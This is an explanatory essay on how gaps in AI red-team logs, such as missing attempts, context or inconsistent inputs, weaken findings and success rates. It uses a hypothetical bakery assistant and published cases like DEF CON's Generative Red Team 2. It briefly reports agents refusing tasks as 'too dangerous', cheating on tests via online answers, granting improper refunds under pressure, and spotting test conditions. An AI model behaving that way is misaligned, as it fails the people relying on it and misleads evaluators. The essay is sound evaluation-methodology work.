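# Gaps in AI red-team records: how missing logs, missing context and inconsistent inputs weaken findings

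## Red-team findings and the records they rest on

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what harm someone could get it to do. The red team plays the part of a malicious or merely troublesome user and tries to draw out behaviour that the system's makers want to prevent, such as abusive text, leaked data or help with a crime. The name comes from war games. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security then took up the term for people who imitate an attacker to test a network.

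AI red teaming has no settled definition. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds potential for misuse to the things a red team looks for. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that the methods are adversarial, though some practitioners object that the term now also covers testing in which nobody imitates an attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a broader scope. It rejects finding clever "gotcha" failures as the goal and argues that teams should also examine the development process and the organisation around a model. Work on an international specification began in April 2025, according to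 *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Under any of these definitions, the team makes claims about how a system behaves, and somebody else may need to check them.

In a hypothetical example, a bakery runs an ordering assistant on its website. The assistant's standing instructions, or system prompt, say that next month's cake flavour is quince and that it must stay secret until the launch. A red team wants to know whether customers can get the assistant to reveal it. A tester opens a chat and tries different ways of coaxing out the flavour, reading each reply before trying again, until they succeed or give up. That whole chat is one attempt, and its transcript is the ordered record from the first input to the last output.

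The team makes 200 attempts through a harness, the software that delivers the inputs, records the results and passes them to a judge. A judge can be a person, a model or a rule. This team uses a rule that an attempt succeeds if the assistant writes "quince" before the tester does. Six attempts succeed. The team reports two findings, which are claims about the system's behaviour based on its tests. The first is that customers can coax the secret out of the assistant. The second is that this works in 3% of attempts, a figure known as the attack success rate.

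### What the archive should hold

The archive is everything the team kept that someone could use to check those two findings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such material into inputs, execution and outputs. The paper covers agents, which are AI systems that use tools and run in a loop, but the division fits a chat assistant just as well.

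Inputs are whatever the system has to work with before it acts. For the bakery, these are the system prompt and the tester's opening message. The archive also needs the configuration, which covers the model version, filters, tools and level of randomness in word choice used during the attempt. An agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the company that supplies the model and partly from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop. Kirgis and colleagues warn that when these sources are hard to tell apart, it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. For example, the bakery's supplier might well put its own instructions before the bakery's.

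During execution, the model runs in a loop. At each step it produces text, often including some reasoning. The text may trigger a tool call, whose result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop continues until some condition stops it, which can take a handful of steps or thousands. Suppose the bakery's assistant checks the stock database during a chat, gets back "quince paste, 40 kg", and mentions it to the customer. A record of the chat window alone would show the leak but not its source.

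Outputs are the final answer and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the judge's input, rubric (the written criteria for success) and decision alongside the answer, because a judge model's verdicts can vary and matching rules are brittle. The bakery's rule, for example, would miss a reply that described a fuzzy yellow relative of the pear. A reader can catch that error if the log includes the reply and the rule, but not if it records only "success: no".

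In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) define a log as any record generated when using an AI system, including times and error codes. They say that an analyst working with existing chatbot logs needs to know the system prompt, the safety filters, the conversation history at each turn, and whether the users knew they were being recorded. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends that evaluators keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, since the logs may make no sense later without them. The provider matters because two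 companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The document also recommends tagging runs to separate debugging from final ones. However, it excludes red-team testing from its scope, so a red team that follows it is applying guidance written for a related practice.

Disclosure practices in red teaming are looser. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found no standard for disclosing the details. Only three exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and only one to a full published dataset, of 38,961 attacks. They propose a bank of questions for red teams, including whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the activity.

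### Four properties of a sound archive

Archivists and drug regulators have thought about this for much longer. The International Council on Archives' *Principles and Functional Requirements for Records in Electronic Office Environments* (2008) treats a record as content together with information about its context and structure. In *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), its guidance to manufacturers, the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls for data that are complete, consistent and accurate. It illustrates context with the number "23", which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Even a result that a laboratory excludes for good scientific reasons stays in the record, along with the investigation that justified excluding it.

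The FDA uses "integrity" for the whole set of properties. Computer security often uses the word more narrowly, for data that nobody has changed without authorization, and this narrow sense is more useful for red-team records. It leaves four distinct properties, and the bakery's archive could lose any one of them while keeping the other three.

An archive is complete if it contains every step of every attempt. If the harness crashes during 30 of 200 attempts and writes nothing for them, the archive is incomplete, however good the other 170 transcripts are.

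Context means the facts outside the transcript that a reader needs to interpret it. Suppose all 200 transcripts are there and correct, but nobody noted whether the bakery's output filter, which blocks replies containing secret words, was on. The six leaks are real, but no one can tell whether they got past the filter or happened while it was off.

Consistency means that the recorded inputs match what the system received, and that any tests being compared used the same inputs and scoring. If the harness cuts every message to 500 characters before sending it but logs the full text, the archive will contain messages that the assistant never received, even though nothing is missing and nobody has altered the files.

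Integrity means that the records have not changed since the events they describe. Suppose the assistant told a French customer that the order would take "quinze minutes", and a colleague later ran a spell-checker over the archive that changed the reply to "quince minutes". Anyone who then reapplies the judge's rule will count seven leaks.

### Five kinds of claim

How much gaps in the records matter depends on what the red team is claiming. Red teams make five kinds of claims, and the records needed to support them differ a good deal.

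| Claim | In the bakery's case | Records the claim needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It happened once | The assistant gave away the flavour | The full transcript of that attempt, its configuration, and the judge's rule and decision |
| It happens at a certain rate | It does so in 3% of attempts | Every attempt, including failures and crashes; the goal of each; what counts as one attempt; the judge's decision on each |
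| System A is worse than system B | The new version leaks more than the old one | The records for a rate, for both systems; proof of matching goals, numbers of tries and scoring; the judge's error rate on each system |
| This caused it | The stock database causes the leaks | Logs of runs that differ only in the suspected cause, with the configuration of each and every outcome |
| It does not happen | The repaired assistant keeps the secret | Every attempt, with proof that the inputs arrived; the team's methods, tools and effort; results of the same methods on a system known to have the weakness |

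The first claim is the easiest to support. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which yields valuable examples without attempting to measure anything. Kirgis and colleagues agree that a few incidents can be enough for a safety finding, partly because people can check rare events by hand. If a reader sees in the transcript that the assistant said "quince" unprompted, the claim is well supported.

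To calculate a rate, evaluators must define what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. The rate also depends on which goals testers pursue. Feffer and colleagues report that testers short of time kept returning to a risk area where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so an overall rate from such an exercise would largely describe that area.

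Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. The first condition is easy to break without noticing. If each try at the bakery's assistant works 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Two teams could therefore publish 3% and 26% for the same assistant without either making an arithmetical mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues add that such faults are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in very fine detail. The logged data for their own case study was not enough, and they had to run new experiments.

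Logs alone are not enough to establish causes. Even if all six leaks followed a look-up in the stock database, that wouldn't show the database caused them, because the assistant may also have consulted it in most of the 194 failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. For the bakery, that means rerunning the attempts with the database disconnected and everything else the same. CSET similarly suggests that tests of safety guardrails always include a version of the model without them.

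Testing can prove that a weakness exists but, as CSET notes, cannot guarantee that none does, although that guarantee is what people most want from a red team. A clean result can set an upper limit on the true rate of harm. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 520 attempts, the size of one widely used public test set, Kaur gives the limit as 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. For the bakery's 200 attempts, it would be about 1.5%.

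Finding no harm in the 520 attempts in Kaur's figures is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A system that does harm once in a hundred attempts would have only a 0.5% chance of completing all 520 without doing harm. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance would be 59%.

All of these limits apply to the procedure the team used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that can change the outcome. This is why the table includes its last entry. If the bakery's testers have never got a secret out of any assistant, their 200 failures mean very little. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, in which the team tries the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. She writes that almost no laboratory reports how often its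 procedure succeeds on such a model.

### What a single gap can do

If the bakery's red team keeps the six successful transcripts, with their configuration and scoring, and deletes the other 194 as clutter, the first finding still holds, because anyone can read how the assistant gave the flavour away. But the archive no longer supports the 3% rate, because it would look the same if the six leaks had come from 60 attempts (10%) or 6,000 (0.1%).

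Kaur also examines a milder, published case. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the document released with the model, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. That supports a rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, which puts the rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response matters more for a release because users receive responses, but nobody outside the company can work it out without the missing count.

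A fivefold uncertainty in a result matters in misuse testing because testers are checking whether a system would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a chemical or biological weapon, and their findings feed into decisions about release. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times and directed agencies to write guidelines for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

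A clean result also needs more evidence behind it when the stakes are high. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who wants to tell a given harm rate from half that rate, starts with even odds between the two, and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs 915 clean attempts if the given rate is one in a hundred, and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand.

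In-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological misuse. When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Basic counts are rarely too dangerous to publish, yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

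## Missing attempts and missing steps

An archive can be missing whole attempts or individual steps within the attempts it holds. The harm from a gap depends partly on its size but mostly on its cause.

### How records go missing

Some attempts never enter the archive. LangChain, a company that makes software for building and testing applications on language models, documents a setting that leaves failed runs out of the log so that the team can retry those examples. This helps when a network fault has spoiled a few runs out of thousands. But for those examples, the log then holds only the retries, so later readers can't tell that the first attempts failed, or why.

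Other records stop partway because the attempt hit a time or length limit or because the file was damaged. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used to read some truncated logs as empty, so a damaged log could look like a run in which nothing had happened. UK AISI's changelog lists a fix that makes Inspect raise an error for these logs instead.

A crash can wipe out a whole batch of attempts. Inspect can save its progress at intervals, and according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, a user who recovers a crashed log can either retry the unfinished attempts or mark them as errors.

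People cause the remaining gaps. Analysts filter out attempts that look broken. Testers throw away attempts that look uninteresting, which in red teaming are usually the failed ones. Some teams keep a score for each attempt but none of the material it was based on.

Losing a few steps can ruin an otherwise good transcript. If the first four messages of a bakery chat are missing, a reader can't tell whether the assistant leaked the word "quince" or just repeated it after the tester. Missing error messages can also hide problems. Dubois and colleagues describe one in AgentHarm, a public test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", a strong hint to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later, and they couldn't have found it in an archive that left out the error messages.

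### Gaps that depend on the outcome

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, a true rate of 5%. If a disk failure deletes 100 attempts at random, about five of them will be successes. That leaves about 45 successes in 900 attempts, which is still 5%, though the estimate is slightly less precise. But if the 100 lost attempts include 25 of the successes, the remaining records give 25 in 900, or 2.8%, a little over half the true rate.

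In general, if the true success rate is *p*, and the archive keeps a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, the rate in the archive is *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)). This equals *p* when *a* equals *b*. When they differ, the archive's rate is wrong, and more testing does not correct it. Ten thousand attempts with the same pattern of losses would again give 2.8%, with a narrower margin of error.

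Red teams have good reason to expect such patterns. Getting a chatbot to reveal a secret can take many messages, so the attempts that come closest to working may also be the most likely to hit a length limit. An agent that falls for an attack does something unusual, which may crash the harness. Missing records can instead make the system look worse than it is, if the software treats refusals as errors and drops those failed attacks from the archive.

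Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, gives some idea of which runs go wrong. In version 4.0, its maintainers adjusted the time, memory and processing power for each task, which reduced timeouts and errors. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and outputs that exceeded the length limit, both of which depend on what the model was doing. Computing resources also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources on an earlier version of the test.

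*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests an attack that steers an agent towards a particular product. For one agent, 23.4% of the ordinary runs ended without a choice the researchers could read, compared with 5.8% of the attacked runs. An analyst who drops these runs before comparing the two conditions therefore excludes about four times as large a share of the ordinary runs as of the attacked ones.

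### Removing incomplete runs

Removing incomplete runs, a routine step in log analysis, therefore looks riskier than it sounds. Dubois and colleagues list it as part of preparing a database of logs. In their worked example, which covers four models and 15 hacking challenges, a line of code keeps only the transcripts marked "complete". They report that 1,247 transcripts remained, but not how many the filter removed.

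They caution that whether to exclude affected logs, fill in missing values or continue with incomplete data depends on the goal of the analysis. Their own goal was to find out whether anything had spoiled a test on which the models had done unexpectedly badly, and the runs that broke off are an obvious place to look. In the transcripts they kept, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" and agents that stopped making progress halfway through. An agent that gives up and ends the run leaves a complete transcript, but one that behaves in much the same way and stalls until it hits a limit may not.

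Dubois and colleagues also checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of samples. This check can reveal a filter that removes more samples from one model than from another, but not one that removes refusals equally from all of them.

Deleting the incomplete runs did no obvious harm in this case, because the logs were used mainly to build a refusal detector, and 1,247 transcripts are plenty for that. When calculating a success rate, deleting them is safe only if incomplete runs are no more or less likely to succeed than complete ones, and an analyst can't check that once they are gone.

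*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) handles exclusions better. Its rules for which runs count appear before the results table. If the test set-up, rather than the agent, determined the outcome, the researchers rerun the task on a clean account. If the agent never writes the email that would have triggered the hazard, that counts as the agent's behaviour. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong, and the researchers excluded runs on that basis. When they restored the excluded runs, no rate moved by more than 0.8 points.

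*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find weaknesses in Android apps, counts every run, including those that timed out or hit a harness failure. Of its 500 runs, 48 scored zero because the agent left nothing that the harness could score, and another 317 produced an exploit that did not work on any of the weaknesses tested. The other 135 runs succeeded, a rate of 27%. Excluding the 48 would have raised the rate to about 30%.

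However, counting every broken run as a failed attack can make a model look secure when it was never tested. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether agents will use a tool planted by an attacker. The benchmark has only two verdicts, so a run that fails for any reason counts as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly ran the benchmark four times with software that sent messages in a format the models' servers did not accept. The servers rejected all 400 requests in each run, so the models received nothing, but the benchmark still reported an attack success rate of 0%, a perfect security score.

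Their remedy is a third verdict, "inconclusive", for attempts that end in a server error, a rejected request, a crash, or a cut-off before the agent has done anything. An agent that received the request and chose not to act still counts as having resisted the attack. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* similarly distinguishes wrong answers, attempts the judge could not decide, and malfunctions.

Inspect has an option to score attempts that ended in an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that the judge then receives whatever existed before the error, which may be an incomplete conversation or no model output at all. A success recorded before the error still counts, but a "failure" may only mean that the conversation ended too soon.

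### How far missing attempts can move a rate

If a team knows how many attempts are missing, it can work out the largest error they could cause without assuming anything about why they vanished. Suppose the archive has *n* attempts, *k* of them successful, and *m* more are missing. The missing attempts contain at least no successes and at most *m*. The full set of *n* + *m* attempts therefore contains between *k* and *k* + *m* successes, and the true rate lies between

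*k* / (*n* + *m*) and (*k* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*).

The distance between the two limits is *m* / (*n* + *m*), the share of attempts that are missing. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* uses the same limits for its unreadable runs and notes that the lower one matches what medical researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis, in which patients who drop out of a trial stay in the count.

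Suppose a red team logs 180 attempts on system A, 9 of them successful, and loses the records of another 20. It reports a 5% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 4.5% (9 in 200) to 14.5% (29 in 200). The same team then tests system B, logs 18 successes in 180 attempts, and again loses the records of another 20.

| | Logged | Missing | Reported rate | Possible rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
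| System A | 9 successes in 180 | 20 | 5% | 4.5% to 14.5% |
| System B | 18 successes in 180 | 20 | 10% | 9% to 19% |

A could be more vulnerable than B, even though B would appear twice as vulnerable in the report, because their ranges overlap between 9% and 14.5%. That would require at least ten successes among A's missing attempts, even if B's had none.

Whether the missing attempts could plausibly reverse the ranking depends on why they are missing. If A's 20 were lost at random and succeed 5% of the time like the others, the chance that ten or more succeeded is less than one in 80 million, so bad luck can't plausibly reverse it. But the ranking could easily be reversed if successful attempts were more likely to be lost, for example because successful attacks on A tend to crash the harness. The team therefore has to find out why the attempts are missing, and if it can't, it should not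 publish the ranking as settled.

It could also have lost fewer attempts. With eight missing from each system, A would have at most 17 successes and B at least 18, so A would rank ahead whatever the missing attempts contained. When both teams made the same total number of attempts, the ranking holds as long as the better system has fewer missing attempts than the gap in recorded successes.

These limits cover only the attempts the team made, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. For system A, applying a 95% Wilson interval to each end of the range widens it to roughly 2.4% to 20%. Most of the extra width on the upper side still comes from the missing attempts.

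Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that puts markers around the user's task, on an agent built on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B. The server rejected up to 71 of the 400 requests with the defence, and 4 without it. The benchmark counts rejected requests as failed attacks, so the attack success rates it reported, 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without, are lower limits. The true rate could be as high as 47.8% with the defence and 31.5% without. The defence could therefore have reduced the success rate by up to 1.5 percentage points or increased it by up to about 17, so the similar reported rates don't show that it had no effect.

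In the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs Bounite and Iklassov compared, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 35.6% under the defence. These figures are probably more accurate than the benchmark's own, though they apply only to the kinds of request the server accepted. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend publishing the share of inconclusive attempts beside every success rate.

All of this requires a value for *m*. If the harness numbers every attempt before it starts, the team can find *m* by counting the gaps in the numbering. Otherwise, the team has to estimate *m*, for instance by tracing messages through other records, and the upper limit is only as accurate as that estimate.

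### Zero successes

Missing attempts weaken a finding most when a team claims that something does not happen. After *n* clean attempts, the upper limit on its rate, *p*, is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives a limit of 1% for 300 clean attempts.

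Suppose the team logged those 300 clean attempts but lost the records of another 30. If the losses had nothing to do with the outcome, the limit stays at 1%, because the 300 logged attempts are still enough to support it. But if all 30 lost attempts were successes, the true rate was 30 in 330, or 9.1%, so losing one record in eleven could hide a rate about nine times the reported limit.

Even one success among the 30 missing attempts would refute the claim that the behaviour does not happen. To keep the worst-case success rate below 1%, the team could lose only three attempts in addition to the 300 it recorded.

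Scoring the lost attempts as failures makes matters worse because it improves the published result. The team would report no successes in 330 attempts and an upper limit of 0.91%, so a less reliable harness would produce a stronger safety claim. Agent Security Bench is an extreme example of this scoring, with runs in which the server rejected all 400 requests. Anyone who applied the rule of three to one of those runs would conclude, with 95% confidence, that attacks succeed less than 0.75% of the time.

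### Archives that keep only successes

Suppose a tester makes 400 attempts, saves the 20 that worked and deletes the rest. The saved records show a success rate of 100%, but the real rate is 5%. Even a reader who knows that 380 attempts are missing, without knowing their results, can only tell that the rate is between 5% and 100%.

A tally would have prevented most of the damage. The note "400 attempts, 20 successes" takes one line and lets readers calculate the 5% success rate, provided they trust that the tester scored the failures correctly. But nobody can search 380 deleted transcripts for successes that the judge missed, or check what the failures had in common with the successes. If all 20 saved attempts mention a birthday, that detail may have made the attack work, or the tester may have mentioned a birthday in all 400.

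Selective saving also makes the saved attacks look more reliable than they are. If each of the 400 prompts had the same 5% chance of working, the saved 20 are just the ones that happened to work, and trying each of them once more would produce about one success. A developer who repeats the test and sees 19 refusals might wrongly conclude that an update has fixed the problem. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that organisers of a public exercise that year advised testers to try each prompt several times to see how often it leads to failure, because a model's output varies at random.

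### Generative Red Team 2

That exercise was Generative Red Team 2, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. Its organiser, the AI Village community, wanted to change what hackers regard as evidence. At AI Village's first event, in 2023, participants had looked for single examples of models behaving badly. When it announced the second event, it wrote that single examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation, and that anyone can dismiss them as flukes.

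*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day exercise that targeted OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that filtered harmful requests and answers. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. To win, they had to show that OLMo's model card, which described what the model should and should not do, needed changing. A panel with members from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports.

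One of the model card's percentage claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer does not contradict that claim, which allows for five in every hundred. Ten in a hundred would be evidence against it, because a model that met the 95% rate would have less than a 3% chance of giving that many. But the questions would also have to be a fair sample of the kind the claim covers. AI Village's *Rubric* therefore had the judges ask how the participant had chosen and manipulated the data, and how much of it there was.

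The platform recorded every prompt and every output. McGregor and colleagues write that this stopped participants from making misleading claims by showing only the failures they had found. It also let the judges check reports against the data, and the judges found that the argument in several submissions did not match it. However, OLMo is freely available, so a participant could in principle have practised on a private copy and brought only the prompts that worked. A complete log of an event can therefore leave out some of the testing.

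The software also gave participants no way to label each output, for example as safe or unsafe, so their judgements ended up in the free text of the reports. No transcripts were missing, but anyone who wanted a success rate had to extract the judgements from that text. McGregor and colleagues call such labels the most powerful addition that organisers could make. While reading the reports, the judges also found that the filter's setting was more permissive than expected, which is a problem of context rather than completeness.

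Before the event, the judges warned in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that they were "not interested in a small collection of jailbreak examples" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but they still received a great many. The most common reason for rejection was that a report demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that the organisers had changed the rules halfway through. They would pay $500 for a report that justified a change to the model card and $50 for a single valid prompt. The panel reviewed the existing reports again and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. It then excluded jailbreaks from that tier because people could mass-produce them. The announcement gave the example of a system that behaves properly 99% of the time, in which a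 tester needs only about 100 guesses on average to find a failure.

One security engineer objected when the judges rejected his individual jailbreaks, and again when they stopped paying for them. After several conversations with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence and ended up with $2,350.

The winner of the prize for best single submission had a similar experience. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer describes asking OLMo for help with laws that do not exist, which it readily summarised. He submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20. This was sensible, because repeating the same eight prompts, however many times, could not show that the model had a problem with legal advice in general. He wrote another 12, and the organisers changed the model card to say that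 the model was no substitute for a qualified professional.

### When one transcript is enough

One complete and authentic transcript proves that an AI system can do what the transcript shows, no matter how many failed attempts are missing from the record. The same is true in ordinary computer security, where a single successful break-in proves that a server can be broken into.

Whether a single transcript is enough depends on the claim being tested. One transcript would refute a model card's claim that the model never gives legal advice, but not a claim that it avoids doing so 95% of the time. AI Village's remark that each example can be dismissed as statistically irrelevant is therefore fair for claims about rates but wrong for absolute claims.

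The severity of a failure also matters. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare events, such as a coding agent deleting a database, to concentrate on not missing any. The decision to take away the agent's access doesn't depend on whether it deletes databases 1% or 2% of the time.

A low success rate is also not very reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300. If a secret is valuable after a single leak, showing that the leak is possible is then nearly the same as showing that it is likely, so one transcript is a good reason to act. Some failures do harm only when they are common, such as giving slightly worse answers to one group of users, and a single transcript of such a failure is a reason to measure how often it happens.

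### Scores without logs

The most extreme gap is an archive with every score but no transcripts. This is common because most tests of AI agents report only whether the agent passed or failed each task. The pass rate may count every attempt correctly and still be misleading about the agent. Kirgis and colleagues argue that scores without logs cannot support credible claims about what agents can do or whether they are safe.

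Their argument follows the steps from a score to a decision. A company sees a score and infers that the agent has a certain ability, then that it will be useful in practice, and then that it is safe to deploy. Each inference can be wrong without changing the score. Some agents have passed security tests by finding the answers in online blogs. Others have failed because a tool was missing or because they refused the task, and both look like inability if the only record is a zero. An agent may also complete its task but do something dangerous on the way.

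The defences that Bounite and Iklassov tested illustrate the last two problems in a security setting. A warning wrapped around the task cut successful attacks on one agent by about 25 percentage points. The logs show that in one run the warning stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it, and that in 76 of those cases the agent never used any tool. The warning did have some real effect, since attacks also succeeded less often when the agent still acted, but a buyer would want to know that the agent had mostly stopped working, which the excellent scores alone don't reveal.

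Kirgis and colleagues' main demonstration uses τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a policy document. They examined results for 13 models, scored by the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five tries. Some tasks had success rates below 5% across all agents, and on some the more capable agents did relatively worse, which is odd if the task is sound. They used these clues to write a rubric, gave two judge models the instructions, the agent's log, its answer and the official solution, and then checked every task by hand.

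Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official solution conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

If every task counts equally, those two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing half a test nearly doubles the average whenever hardly anyone passes that half, whether its tasks are broken or merely difficult. The doubling therefore matters less than the finding that the tasks were broken, which Kirgis and colleagues needed the logs to establish.

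They also looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The overall score doesn't show this difference, which is the result that matters to a red team.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that the real remedy is to build better tests. They agree in principle but reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents take on longer and vaguer tasks. The airline test supports them, because people found its faults only by reading what the agents had done. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a 2026 audit, adds an example from attack testing, where 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent, though each run counted as an attack.

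To the objection that only results matter, they reply that a test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, so how an agent succeeded matters too. An agent that copied the answer from a blog will not find a blog that answers a customer's private problem. This is convincing for claims about ability. It matters less when a red team is trying to show that a harmful result is possible, because an unexpected route is often what the team hoped to find. The team still needs the log to know what the route was.

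The last objection is that log analysis can itself be unreliable. Logs can run to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the reader is usually another model, which makes its own errors. The analysis also costs money that could pay for more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than running extra attempts.

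Their own figures only partly support this reply. One judge model, GPT-5, flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, but the manual check found that 12 of those were sound. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly flagged nine. Both caught over 90% of the real faults, which made them useful for deciding what to read, but they raised too many false alarms to give the final verdict. Human reviewers also disagreed. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two groups reached different conclusions on nine of them. With the logs available, they can debate each of those nine tasks.

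## Missing context

A complete transcript can still leave a reader unsure what it proves. A team can check for this by giving a competent reader only the transcript and asking which system the team tested, what information and instructions the system had, and what the tester was trying to do. If the reader can't answer one of these questions from the transcript, the answer needs to be elsewhere in the archive.

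Many transcripts will not show what the tester was trying to do. A harness can print the system prompt at the top of every transcript, but somebody has to write down the tester's aim. Automated judges need this information too. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in agents that operate computers, gives its judge model the target of each attack, an explanation of it, the method and the category of harm, along with the record of what the agent did.

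### What the system had to work with

Whether an answer counts as a failure can depend on the system prompt. Suppose a customer asks a bakery's assistant which cake to get excited about, and it answers "quince". That is a leak if the prompt tells the assistant to keep the flavour secret until launch, but good salesmanship if the cake has launched and the bakery has rewritten the prompt to promote it. *AgentHazard* states in one sentence that the researchers added no safety-oriented system prompts. Its results therefore describe how the models behave by default, and a company that uses such a prompt knows that its own system differs.

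Filters cause a similar ambiguity. When the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't share that," either the model refused, or it wrote "quince" and the output filter replaced its reply with a stock apology. If the bakery later removes the filter, the secret leaks only in the second case.

Generative Red Team 2 had a problem of this kind. The organisers could have set its filter, WildGuard, to insert a guaranteed refusal whenever it caught a harmful request. Instead, they had the system prompt the main model, OLMo, a second time with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo might not follow. McGregor and colleagues write that this made the system more susceptible to jailbreaks. The judges noticed this permissive setting while reading the reports, but the participants could not see it.

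A harmful answer from that event could therefore have two causes. WildGuard might have missed the request, which calls for a better filter, or it might have caught the request and OLMo answered anyway, which calls for a different setting. This ambiguity affected much of the evidence, because the vast majority of submissions challenged the model card's claims about filtering. The harmful answers still show that the two models could produce them when connected in that way. But they don't show that the same attacks would get past a WildGuard that could block requests outright, and any success rate calculated from them applies only to that set-up. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the whole system's performance, not just the model's.

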